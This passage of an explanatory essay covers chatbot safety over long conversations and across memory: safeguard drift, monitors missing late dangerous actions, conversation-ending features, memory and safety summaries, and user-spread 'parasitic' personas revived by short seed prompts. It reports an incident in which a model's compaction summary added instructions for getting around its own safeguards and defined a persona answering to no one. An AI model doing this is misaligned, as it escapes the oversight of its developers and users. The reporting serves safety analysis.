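OpenAI has since described a more serious version of the problem that Microsoft noticed. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), the company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

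The chatbot's training is still intact, but it influences the replies less as the text of the conversation builds up. Starting a new conversation should restore that influence. A cap on session length prevents this kind of gradual change.

According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, The Wall Street Journal linked extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, mostly involving the model GPT-4o. This link does not establish that the conversations caused the deaths.

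A model that monitors for danger can also miss more in a long record. According to Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, Anthropic researchers found in May 2026 that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when those actions came towards the end of a long interaction. Operators who ask a fresh copy of a model to review another copy's work would therefore do better to give it the record in short pieces.

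Most of OpenAI's remedies let the conversation continue. ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions, and in 2025 OpenAI began passing sensitive conversations to models that it considered safer. To test new models, it also wrote difficult long conversations based on real ones. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations.

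A year later, as Digital Trends reported, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies during extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99%, someone who sent 100 messages in such a conversation could expect about one reply that broke the policies, and one bad answer may be enough to harm a person in crisis.

The break reminders work less well than OpenAI intended. In 2026, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that it suggested breaks much less often than it should, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*.

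Some chatbots can now end a conversation because of its content. Anthropic gave two of its models this ability in August 2025 for rare cases of persistent abuse (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). In November 2026, Chip's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026) reported that ChatGPT can end a conversation if a user keeps returning to violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily block the account if this happens again.

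Unlike a fixed limit, this kind of ending can come at any point in a conversation, so it could interrupt a fast change as well as a slow one. But it works only if the software recognises the danger in time. A fixed turn limit doesn't depend on that judgement, and nothing said in the conversation can change it.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Microsoft was preparing to connect Bing conversations while it still limited their length. On 4 May 2023, eleven weeks after introducing the cap, Microsoft (2023) announced that Bing would move from single-use sessions to chat history and persistent chats.

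According to Microsoft's safety document, Bing sent the model each new message along with the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results. Clearing the context deleted only the recent conversation. A memory feature adds text from earlier conversations to the model's input, so a new conversation starts with the same weights but different input.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude carries information from one chat to another in two ways. It writes a summary of a user's past chats, and the user can read and edit that summary. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work* explains that Claude can also search those chats, for instance when a user asks to continue where they left off. By late 2026, memory was on by default in Claude's plans for individuals. Anthropic says memory turns Claude from a "stateless chat interface" into a collaborator whose understanding builds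 over time.

Switching to another company's chatbot may not give a user a fresh start either. According to Maginative's *Anthropic Brings Project-Based Memory to Paid Claude Users*, ChatGPT has had memory since April 2024 and Google's Gemini since February 2025, and Anthropic built tools to move a user's stored memory from either into Claude.

Anthropic tested whether memory would reinforce harmful patterns or make Claude too accommodating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). These tests make sense because a summary can carry a conversation's influence into later sessions.

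Summaries also connect the parts of a single long job. When a coding session outgrows the model's context, the software can replace the older text with a summary, a step that OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, calls compaction. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, a model writing such a summary added instructions for getting around its own safeguards, according to Channel 24's *Моделі OpenAI почали вважати себе рівними людям*. The instructions described a new persona that answered to no company or government and had no duty to obey the user.

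It is unclear from Channel 24's account whether the model then acted as that persona. If the summary had replaced the earlier text, the model would have begun its next stretch of work with those instructions in its context. Operators take the same risk when they let the inspector write its own handover notes. They could reduce it by having a fresh copy write the notes from the factory's records.

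### Personas that users carry between chats

Some users have kept a changed persona going by hand. Adele Lopez's forum post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes people who believed they had "awakened" a being inside ChatGPT. The personas wrote at length about spirals, consciousness and AI rights. Lopez manually searched hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, and found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April, nearly always in people who had used GPT-4o.

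The users saved the personas as text. Lopez uses "spore" for a collection of information that defines one persona, so that a user can bring it back in a new chat. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out the same general kind of persona in anyone's chatbot. People posted guides to making spores and often moved their personas to other companies' models. They also copied messages back and forth so that two personas could converse. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one user joked in a comment that CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes.

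Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. This is the closest the post comes to an experiment, and it suggests a short text can bring on the change in a new conversation that has had no time to drift. A single message may therefore be enough to restore a persona that took weeks to emerge in one person's chats.

The posts are public, so the search establishes that people did these things. Lopez looked specifically for such cases and had no random sample for comparison, so the search can't show how common they were. Lopez also saw few full transcripts, so it is often unclear how a persona began or how much the user had encouraged it. Many users wanted a persona to appear, and a model that plays a character described in its input has not clearly changed its values.

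The evidence on ChatGPT's memory feature is mixed too. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to a user's past chats, and some users credited this with helping their personas last. But the surge had begun about ten days earlier, so Lopez thought a 27 March model update was the more likely cause. Nobody compared similar users with memory on and off.

Lopez likens the personas to parasites that use people to spread. One commenter objected that this ignores the users' reasons, because saving the chatbot's text was misguided kindness if they believed it was a sentient being in trouble. Lopez replied that the users' motives don't determine whether a persona harms them. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, accepts the comparison but notes that the account so far is mostly descriptive and asks what predictions would follow from it.

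On either view, the text survived the reset because people outside the system wanted it to. Operators who plan for carry-over tend to think of notes and saved states, which they control, but an inspector's copies will also talk to factory managers, officials and translators. If one copy tells a sympathetic translator that it dreads the end of the hour, the translator can write down its words and read them to the next copy.

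### What memory is good for

Short sessions remove useful context along with harmful context. Axios compares a chatbot without memory to a brilliant intern who forgets everything when the meeting ends. This hardly matters for a question about a film, but a programmer tracking down a fault in a large system can't start again every five messages. The 1% of Bing conversations that ran to 50 messages may have included some of the most useful ones.

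A reset can also remove a protection. Someone might write about wanting to hurt a neighbour in one chat, then ask an innocent-looking question about the neighbour's daily routine in a new one. A model without access to the first chat would have no reason to treat the question with caution.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry earlier signs of danger into later ChatGPT conversations (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A separate model writes them, ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In difficult test cases that ran across several conversations, safe replies increased by 52% where a user might harm others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. People judging everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with the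 summaries and replies without them.

Common Sense Media's tests, as reported by TechRadar, suggest that parental alerts may fail when an account has no history. Researchers opened new teenage accounts linked to parents and spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. None of those conversations triggered an alert. The researchers eventually got alerts from older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations.

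Developers therefore carry over only selected text. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project so that one subject does not affect another, and users can open an incognito chat that carries nothing into later chats. The safety summaries are even narrower, and closely resemble the one-line warning about repeat senders that an inspector's operators could put at the start of each episode.

The safety summaries can contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety, but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken warning may make a chatbot needlessly careful with a user in later chats.
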